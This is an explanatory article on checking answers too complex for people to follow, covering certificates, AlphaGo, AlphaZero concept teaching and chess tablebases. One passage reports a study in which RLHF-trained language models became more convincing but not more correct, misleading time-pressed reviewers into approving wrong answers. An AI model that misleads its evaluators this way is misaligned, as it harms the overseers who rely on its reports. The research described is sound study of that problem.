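# Verifying outputs that exceed human comprehension

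## What does it mean to check an answer you cannot understand?

Verifying outputs that exceed human comprehension means deciding whether to accept an answer that no person can follow, such as a move in a game, a proof, a design or a prediction. One recent case is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a mistake. Another is the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People have always relied on calculations they could not repeat, but capable machines have made the problem common.

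The *producer* is the person or system that generates an answer, such as an AI model, and the *checker* is the person, program or procedure that decides whether to accept it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and the *checking advantage* is how much easier it is. A *certificate* is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without knowing how the producer found it.

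### A factorisation from 1903

In 1644 Marin Mersenne, a French friar, listed the exponents n up to 257 for which he believed 2ⁿ − 1 to be prime. The list included 67. Mersenne obviously did not test every number on it, as the historian Leo Corry notes in *Hunting Prime Numbers*. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, though according to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online catalogue of primes, he did so without finding its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, supplied them:

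2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

(A popular story has Cole multiplying this out on a blackboard in silence, to loud applause, after "three years of Sundays" of work. Corry traces it to the mathematician E. T. Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust.)

To check the result, double the number 1 sixty-seven times, subtract 1, and multiply the two factors. The multiplication is easiest in three pieces, because 193,707,721 is 193 million plus 707 thousand plus 721:

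| Piece | Product |
|---|---|
| 761,838,257,287 × 193,000,000 | 147,034,783,656,391,000,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 707,000 | 538,619,647,901,909,000 |
| 761,838,257,287 × 721 | 549,285,383,503,927 |
| Sum | 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 |

Finding the factors was much harder. Cole first searched the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor, using shortcuts that ruled out most candidates in bulk, and found none. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, since any such pair yields factors through the identity a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). He narrowed the candidates for a using conditions on its remainders after division by 5, 7, 13 and other numbers, until he reached a = 381,015,982,504, with b = 380,822,274,783. The two factors are the difference and the sum of these numbers.

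A person who multiplies the factors together needs none of this and does not have to trust Cole. The check would work even if he had guessed them. The answer here is "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime", the two factors are the certificate, and the checking advantage is the difference between the work Cole did to find the factors and the few minutes it takes to multiply them by hand. The certificate proves only that answer. Showing that the two factors are themselves prime takes separate work.

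Lucas's readers were worse off because they had no factors to multiply. Cole reports that Lucas had announced, based on his calculations, that 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite (not prime). Lucas was right about the first but wrong about the second, since Corry lists 89 among the exponents that give primes. His readers had the same grounds for believing the false statement as the true one.

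The checker's advantage depends on the producer's tools. A computer now finds Cole's factors in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, so little of the advantage remains for that number. The advantage is still large for larger numbers. In 1997 a team led from Purdue University used about 100,000 computer hours to split a 167-digit number into two factors, and confirming the result still takes one multiplication.

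### Where certificates exist and where they run out

Programmers can build the same idea into software. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that output a certificate with every answer. For example, a program might determine whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If they can, the program supplies such a colouring. If they can't, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because alternating two colours around such a loop always leaves two joined points with the same colour. Either way, the user can confirm the answer without looking at the program, which its makers may even keep secret, as Mehlhorn remarks in *Certifying Algorithms*.

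A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, prompted some of this work. In 1991 its developers added a program that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had rejected, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The drawing immediately showed that the program was wrong, but finding the bug took days. Checkers have bugs too. A published LEDA checker for pairing problems, such as matching the clients of a dating service, did not test whether anyone had two partners. Alkassar and colleagues therefore recommend formally proving that the checker is correct, which is feasible because checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check.

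The usual explanation for why checking an answer is easier than producing one is that producing it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap lies in the work of going through candidates, since anyone with a checker can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one. Whether a shortcut can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, the central open problem of theoretical computer science.

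Factoring is a favourable case because its check is exact. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational advantage of checking from a factual one (recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (readers can see that Shakespeare's prose is great without being able to write it). When the check is an approximate judgement of quality, using it to choose answers raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any single answer is good. The factual advantage can also fail. Davidson and colleagues taught language models invented facts, then retrained them on changed answers. The models gave the new answer to a direct question, but when asked to confirm or reject a proposed answer, they often accepted both the old answer and the new one, in which case the check cannot help choose between them.

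### Four meanings of understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding "a protean concept". For checking, it helps to separate four things it can mean: following each step of an answer, surveying the whole, knowing why the result holds, and predicting new cases. Anyone who can multiply can follow each step of the check on Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 and survey the whole, since it fits on a page. But the multiplication does not explain why 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite while 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, or help predict whether 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime.

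A person may also be able to predict new cases and still not know why. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives the example of numbers that are sums of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is again such a sum, 65 = 8² + 1². School algebra proves this in general:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The proof is short, every step is easy, and the formula works for any new pair, but Avigad says it leaves the result "mysterious". A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares must also be a sum of two squares. This explains why the result holds, and the same reasoning works in other number systems, where it gives a similar rule for numbers of the form a² + 2b².

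A person can follow individual steps of a proof that is too long to survey as a whole. Avigad notes that programs that solve large logical puzzles have produced proofs terabytes long. A person could check a randomly chosen line of such a proof, but nobody could read all of it. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, accordingly distinguishes local from global surveyability, with a "mesoscopic" kind in between that involves grasping a group of steps together. Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable. *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) interprets this as a condition for calling something a proof, and expresses doubt that people use the word so strictly.

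Outside mathematics, the standard example is the eclipse. Grimm opens *Understanding as knowledge of causes* by contrasting knowing that an eclipse occurred with understanding why. Babylonian astronomers predicted likely dates for lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records, with no physical account of the cause, while a modern schoolchild knows the cause but could not predict a date. Even the right explanation may not be enough for understanding. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that one must also grasp the explanation, which roughly means recognising instances of the properties it mentions. On that view, a pupil who recites that the Moon blocks the Sun but cannot tell blocking from mere nearness has not understood much.

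Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, distinguish verifying a proof from understanding it. They argue that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, which consists of a tree of goals and subgoals and the reasoning that led from each goal to the next. Someone can confirm every line without knowing why the lines come in that order. Avigad, however, points out that mathematicians usually gain confidence in an ordinary proof by understanding it, and rarely by spelling out its formal steps, where a single error would invalidate the whole proof. Understanding therefore helps catch errors, and a person who checks a proof without it needs a substitute.

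### Right but incomprehensible, wrong but persuasive

Trying to understand an answer is still an unreliable way to check it, and two terms from computer science describe how it fails. A checker is *complete* if it accepts the producer's correct answers, and *sound* if it rejects every incorrect one, including those designed to fool it. Someone who judges answers by whether they make sense will reject correct answers that are too strange to follow, a failure of completeness, and accept errors that read well, a failure of soundness.

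Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come close to measuring both. They gave high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group of 25 also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and rated whether the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. This group accepted 87% of answers when they rated the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers with traces they found helpful, and rejected about 47% of the right answers with traces they found unhelpful.

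Failing to follow a trace was still informative. Participants judged answers more accurately when the trace had not helped (67% against 56%), because most of those answers were wrong. Participants who saw traces also accepted more of the right answers than those who saw only the answers (75% against 60%), and the same share of the wrong ones (54%). This is a milder result than the paper's summary suggests. Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted fewer of the wrong answers (47%), but with 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, that difference could be due to chance.

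Other studies suggest what makes an error persuasive. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students labelled an incorrect AI response correct in 68% of their judgements on seven questions about digital circuits, which the paper attributes to plausible explanations. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible.

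The opposite problem, correct work that people cannot assess, appears when training rewards correctness alone. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model this way on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but people working under time limits found its solutions hard to evaluate. When the researchers also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, people judged them more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems. This loss is known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a second model to rewrite the first one's solutions in checkable form, which nearly avoided the tax, with accuracy going from 57.0% to 56.9%. They did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

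### Ways to check without understanding

Someone who cannot follow an answer still has several ways to deal with it. They can learn from it afterwards, as players do when they study a machine's games. They can leave the check to a program they have good reason to trust. They can break the judgement into smaller ones they can make, or use the answer and observe the consequences. Or they can accept the answer because its producer has been reliable on similar questions.

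Which of these checks will work depends first on whether a certificate exists. If one does, a tool or a patient person can check it, and the producer's honesty doesn't matter, as with Cole's factors. Most questions have no certificate, and then a lot depends on how soon the outcome is known. A weather forecaster can build up a record within a season because each day's forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. A forecast for the year 2100 can't be tested in time to help anyone who has to act on it now. Observing consequences also requires that people can undo the mistakes they discover. A company can withdraw a faulty software update within hours, but an engineer who learns of a design error when a bridge collapses has learned of it too late, so the design needs to be checked before the bridge is used.

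It also matters whether the producer is rewarded for passing the check. LEDA's faulty program was not rewarded for passing, and its errors fell wherever the bug put them. Many language models, by contrast, are rewarded in training for answers people approve of, so an error that reviewers miss earns the same reward as a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with reviewers who had three to ten minutes per answer. The training made models more convincing but not more often right, and the rate at which reviewers approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. A good record with such reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts the errors they missed as successes.

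## Can people learn from superhuman game moves afterwards?

Players who cannot follow a machine's move when they first see it may still learn from it once they know how the game went and have studied the machine's calculations. Chess and Go are good games for testing this because programs have been stronger than any human player at both for years, and game records show how people played before and after programs surpassed them.

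### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth, which is usually thought to give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

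Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly, according to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by emeraldemon, one player passed on a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move of AlphaGo's, apparently this one. Google said that, going by its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. (It gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee himself played and which won him his only game of the match, so moves that unlikely are not beyond people.)

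Some people understood the shoulder hit quickly. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo and then advised its developers. The move puzzled him too, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) gave a similar explanation the same day. AlphaGo had played an odd-looking move in that area at move 15 and added to it at move 29, and the shoulder hit made the plan work, ending with about ten points of territory there. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading, according to *AlphaGo Scores Another Win…* (2016) in the American Go E-Journal. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that people were rethinking moves they had regarded as bad (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). By September, Gu Li had joined Fan Hui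 and another professional in writing detailed commentaries on the match, which included AlphaGo's own assessments during play (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

But a win is weak evidence about any single move, and later analysis suggests that this one did not decide the game. In *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, the main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger Go program, reports that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes around move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves about as good. Before any search, KataGo's network already gives the move about 25% of its initial weight. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would first make one other exchange of moves and then play the same shoulder hit. The commentators who took the move for a mistake were wrong, but calling it the winning move overstates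 its importance.

### Understanding or rationalisation?

Kierulf's account may be right, but he knew the result when he wrote it. It is easy to explain almost any stone a winner plays this way, since every stone has some relation to the others. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words. The sequences that follow from it are not very complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Players rely on intuition for that, and professionals now shape theirs by practising with programs.

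The person who started the LessWrong discussion, who has never played Go, describes a stricter test. The learner sees a series of similar-looking boards and says whether a move like move 37 would be good on each, where it should go, and why. The series has to include boards where the move would be bad, because otherwise a learner could pass by always choosing the surprising move. Someone who answers correctly but cannot give reasons has learned to predict new cases without knowing why the moves work. Their correct answers are still better evidence of learning than a fluent account of a single game.

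### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already identified many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack.

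AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores sequences of moves. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers represent a concept as another list of the same length, a vector v, chosen so that positions from good lines of play score higher on it than positions from worse ones.

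They first collected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best and several lines it rated worse. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the best line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those at the same step of worse line j, the task is to

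minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Here v·z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small leaves most entries at zero, which makes the vector *sparse*, so each concept draws on few activations. The problem is also *convex*, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

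Suppose, as an invented example with three activations, that the best line leads to (2, 9, 4) and a worse line to (3, 1, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) scores them 9 and 1, so it satisfies the constraint with a single non-zero entry. Taken literally, the constraints would also allow a vector of zeros, which is even sparser, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum margin. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that good lines avoid, such as losing a piece.

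Many of the vectors found this way are familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice, first for teachability. For each vector, they gathered other positions that met the same constraints. They then chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

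The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the representations of AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those of the human games in 7,857, although the raw positions varied about equally. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions taken from either set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it with less error than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. Because the filter compares the two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, a concept could pass and still be familiar to some players.

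The surviving concepts had no names, and the researchers tried to teach them through puzzles rather than words. Each puzzle was a position that met a concept's constraints, with AlphaZero's move as the answer. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. If Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop goes to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

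### Testing four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which were different for each player. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The published scores are anonymous.

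| Player | Before study | After study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, but the sample is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If scores were as likely to fall as to rise, a split at least that uneven among the ten that changed would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But eight rises and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero, compared with about seven using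 the published figures. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group, which a larger sample would not fix. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the final test, so nobody knows how much the particular concepts mattered. The players may simply have learned that the natural move was often wrong and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top grandmasters look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is a fair point about how they play in general, but these players had just seen a dozen or more answers showing what kind of move the test rewarded. Puzzles in which the ordinary move was best would have helped to show whether the players had learned the concepts or only to look for strange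 moves.

The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that grandmasters may already know these concepts and miss the moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The bishop puzzle fits this, since provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea and the unusual part is the queen sacrifice several moves later. The 2023 version by Schut and colleagues also reports that players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Weaker calculation can explain low scores, but it does not easily explain the improvement, since a few dozen puzzles are unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much better. The players more likely learned which ideas were worth calculating. A control group would have shown whether that meant learning AlphaZero's concepts or only expecting odd moves.

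Study did not always help. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material to gain space before studying that concept. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that kept the extra material, but in AlphaZero's calculations that rook was misplaced.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

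Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed a far larger body of play, more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, but did not run an experiment. For each move, KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. A move with a 47% chance of winning, where KataGo's choice had 50%, would score 97.

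Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and superhuman programs became available. The analysis controls for differences between individual players, so the arrival of stronger newcomers does not explain the rise. Most moves scored 0.60 percentage points higher than before. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 per player, so each player gave away about 18 percentage points less over those 30 moves.

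The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the records. After 2016 and 2017, these novel moves came earlier, and their quality improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as that of other moves. In the regression, novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before the change and 0.09 below afterwards. They had almost caught up, although Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* gives the impression that they had become better than known moves.

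Shin and colleagues report that other researchers have since confirmed the rise in quality, including Choi and colleagues in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2022). The evidence that AI caused the rise comes mainly from its timing, since the analysis has no comparison group of professionals who did not use the programs.

### Memorised openings

Professionals could have improved just by memorising the programs' openings, and some certainly copied them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a corner invasion that players had long thought unsuitable early in the game, because the textbook sequence makes the opponent too strong outside the corner. AlphaGo skipped some of the textbook exchanges, so the opponent gained less strength there. Within about a year of the Lee match, at least one professional had tried this in an official game, and the Korean professional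 Kim Jiseok had won a tournament game using another of AlphaGo's corner sequences.

Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves because their earlier work suggested that learning from AI was concentrated there. Memorising also helps most in those moves, so they tested in several ways whether it explained their results. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier sequence on record, yet quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent left KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The rise in novelty was almost the same when the researchers added to the record 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the change, so that human copies of those moves would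 no longer count as novel.

This is good evidence that players did more than memorise whole sequences from the first move. It is weaker evidence against memorised corner patterns, which a player can use even when the whole-board position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be memorised from another program or from KataGo's second choice. Some of the improvement after move 20 is probably better judgement, but the study cannot separate it from this kind of memory. KataGo's developer suspects that new openings matter less than practice, because programs give players fast, consistent feedback on their mistakes and small opening advantages seldom decide games between people.

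### Who checks the engine?

In both studies, a program grades the human moves. The chess study counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, even when others were as good. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also held the draw and gave a human opponent chances to make a mistake (quoted in the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues). Another puzzle was a draw with several adequate moves, and the researchers list this as a shortcoming of their method.

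A less visible problem with the Go study is that professionals practise with programs similar to KataGo, which scored their play. If these programs all overrated some corner pattern, professionals who adopted it would get higher scores while playing worse. Results between professionals would not reveal this, since one side wins each game whatever the standard of play. Games against a fixed outside opponent would be a better test. So would positions with known answers, but these are rare outside the chess endings with few pieces covered by tablebases (tables of perfect play).

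KataGo's judgement still deserves a lot of weight because programs of its strength beat professionals, but these programs still have weaknesses. KataGo's developer notes that professionals can occasionally outcalculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, and people have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge. When a professional's moves come closer to KataGo's, the professional has learned something from programs of that kind, but if KataGo is wrong about a move, a higher score from KataGo will not reveal the error.

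## What do perfect endgame tables give people who cannot explain them?

A computer can work out the exact result of a chess ending with few pieces, whereas KataGo can be wrong about a Go move. A tablebase gives the exact result for every position with a given set of pieces, usually with the number of moves to the end. Anyone can look up these results online, but there are many that nobody can explain, so tablebases are a good way to study what people gain from correct answers alone.

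### Working backwards from the end

Programmers build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works backwards. In a simple example, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one, two or three counters, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the player to move loses.

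Two rules fill in the rest. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.

| Counters | A move can leave | Player to move | Moves to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | lost | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | won | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | won | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | won | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | lost | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | won | 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | won | 3 |
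| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | won | 3 |
| 8 | 5, 6, 7 | lost | 4 |

(The last column counts both players' moves and assumes that the winner hurries and the loser delays.)

The table doesn't contain the rule behind these results, which is that a player facing a multiple of four loses. The opponent can answer one counter with three, two with two and three with one, which always brings the pile down to the next multiple of four. Someone who knows this can work out that the correct move from a pile of 1,002 counters is to take two, but the table alone doesn't help with that pile.

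In chess, the program starts from every position in which Black is checkmated. It then finds the positions from which White can move into one of these. Next it finds the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a known White win, and it continues this way, one step further from mate each time. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a version by the American computer scientist Ken Thompson, which keeps one set of positions that White wins in i moves and another that Black loses in i moves. After the program has done the same for Black's wins, the remaining positions are draws. Programmers have also used retrograde analysis in solving checkers and nine men's morris, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

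A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first. It also needs the table for every piece a pawn could become. In *Op1*, the chess website Lichess gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and pawn, which depends on 175 eight-piece endings. If the program considered only promotions to a queen, it would need eight, but some of its results would be wrong.

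### Checking a whole table one entry at a time

A user can check the counter table without knowing how anyone built it. The entry for an empty pile follows from the rules of the game. For every other pile, the user confirms that the entry follows from the entries for the piles a move can leave. If every entry passes this check, the whole table is right. To see why, suppose some entries were wrong, and take the wrong one with the fewest counters. The piles it leads to are smaller, so their entries are right. Since the entry follows from them, it must be right too, which contradicts the assumption.

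The check has to cover every entry. Suppose someone mistakenly marks four as won. Filling in the rest by the usual rules, they would then mark five as lost, and six, seven and eight as won. Five and eight are now wrong too, but each of these later entries follows from the ones below it, so only the check on four reveals the mistake, and a spot check could easily miss it.

Chess adds a difficulty, because pieces can go back to where they came from. Suppose White's only move in position A leads to position B, and Black's only move in B leads back to A. If a table lists both as won for White, both entries pass the check, because White can move from A to a position listed as won, and Black has no move from B that avoids one. Each entry depends on the other being correct, but White never gives mate, so the true result is a draw.

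The distance counts rule this out. If a position is listed as won in nine moves, counting both sides' moves, the winning side must have a move to a position that the opponent loses in eight, and every reply there must lead to a win in seven or fewer. The count falls with each move and cannot fall below zero, so play has to end in checkmate. The circle would require A to have a lower count than itself, which is impossible. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) builds the same requirement into its definition of a winning strategy, in which White either mates at once or makes a move after which every Black reply leads to a position that is itself winning by this definition.

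Draws need no count, because a player in a drawn position either has no legal move (stalemate) or can move to another drawn position, and so never has to lose.

Some tables count the moves to the next winning capture or promotion instead of to mate. Lichess points out that this also guarantees progress, because a game has only so many pieces to capture and pawns to promote.

The distances are therefore a certificate for the whole table. Each check is exact, unlike most of the judgements people make when they split up an argument, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can do one by hand. Doing all of them takes a program, so trusting a tablebase means trusting a program to do a simple job correctly trillions of times.

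### What the tables changed

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a lone knight defends against two bishops, and concluded that the bishops could not win once the defender had reached it. Later authorities agreed. In 1972 the endgame expert John Roycroft showed that the bishops could force the defender out of this position, but he left open whether the defender could set it up again in another corner.

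Thompson's chess computer, Belle, answered the question in 1983. Roycroft reported in *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (EG, 1983) that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and from almost every other, apart from some short draws. The longest win takes 66 moves before the first capture. Roycroft suspected that the right figure was 67, but later tables give 66. He warned against blind trust in computers but found the demonstration convincing. He had ten printouts of play to go on, but only the whole table could prove that every defence fails.

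Larger tables produced much longer wins. These are the longest known, counted in White's moves until mate or until a capture or promotion that leaves a simpler win:

| Pieces, including kings | Moves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115 |
| 6 | 243 |
| 7 | 517 |
| 8 | 584 |

The length of the longest forced win roughly doubled with each added piece up to seven, so people expected eight pieces to need more than 1,000 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). The physicist Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves, but nobody has searched all the eight-piece endings, so a longer one may exist.

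These wins conflict with the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed 75 moves for two bishops against a knight and five other endings. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992, after tables had revealed even longer wins. A table that ignores the rule can therefore be correct in listing a position as won, even though a tournament player could only draw it. The correspondence chess federation, by contrast, has let players claim a win on the evidence of a six-piece table since 2014 and a seven-piece one since 2020, however many moves the win would take.

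Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished a complete, free set of seven-piece tables in 2018, which covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes (revoof, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*). That is about a third of a bit per position, so the results must be highly regular, but no person can read that regularity in its compressed form.

Eight pieces allow about 90 times as many positions as seven. *Tablebase revelations* (IRLchess, February 2026) reported that Lichess had put a partial eight-piece set online. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file, except those where one side has only a king and a pawn. That is only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach have such a pair of pawns. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that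 could in principle build the rest on ordinary hardware. The full set would need 2,520 tables and up to two petabytes of storage, and he does not expect it before the end of 2030.

### Learning from a table

Walter Browne, the US champion, was one of the first people to test himself against a table when he played Belle in the late 1970s. He had a queen against a rook, which players regarded as a standard win and which never takes more than 35 moves with perfect play. He failed to win within fifty moves, studied the ending, and won on his second attempt. Two games by one player are thin evidence, but they suggest that someone can know an ending is won and still be unable to win it, and that practice can help.

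A table can also settle a single decision. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and Lichess now shows it instantly. Someone who doubts the verdict can try any other move and use the table to see how it loses. Most answers people cannot understand offer less than this, but refuting each alternative separately does not explain why the corner is the right square.

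Roycroft asked Thompson for printouts that marked every equally good move, and used them to identify five phases in the play of the two bishops. First White frees a trapped bishop, which takes 11 or 12 moves. The defender then heads for the Kling and Horwitz position, and in the third phase White forces the defender out of it. In the fourth, the defender struggles for freedom and ends up at the edge, and in the fifth the knight is lost. A player could learn these phases as a plan, but the plan doesn't help with the hardest part, the fourth phase, which takes about 23 moves and which EG describes as "characterised at times by excruciating slowness and mystery".

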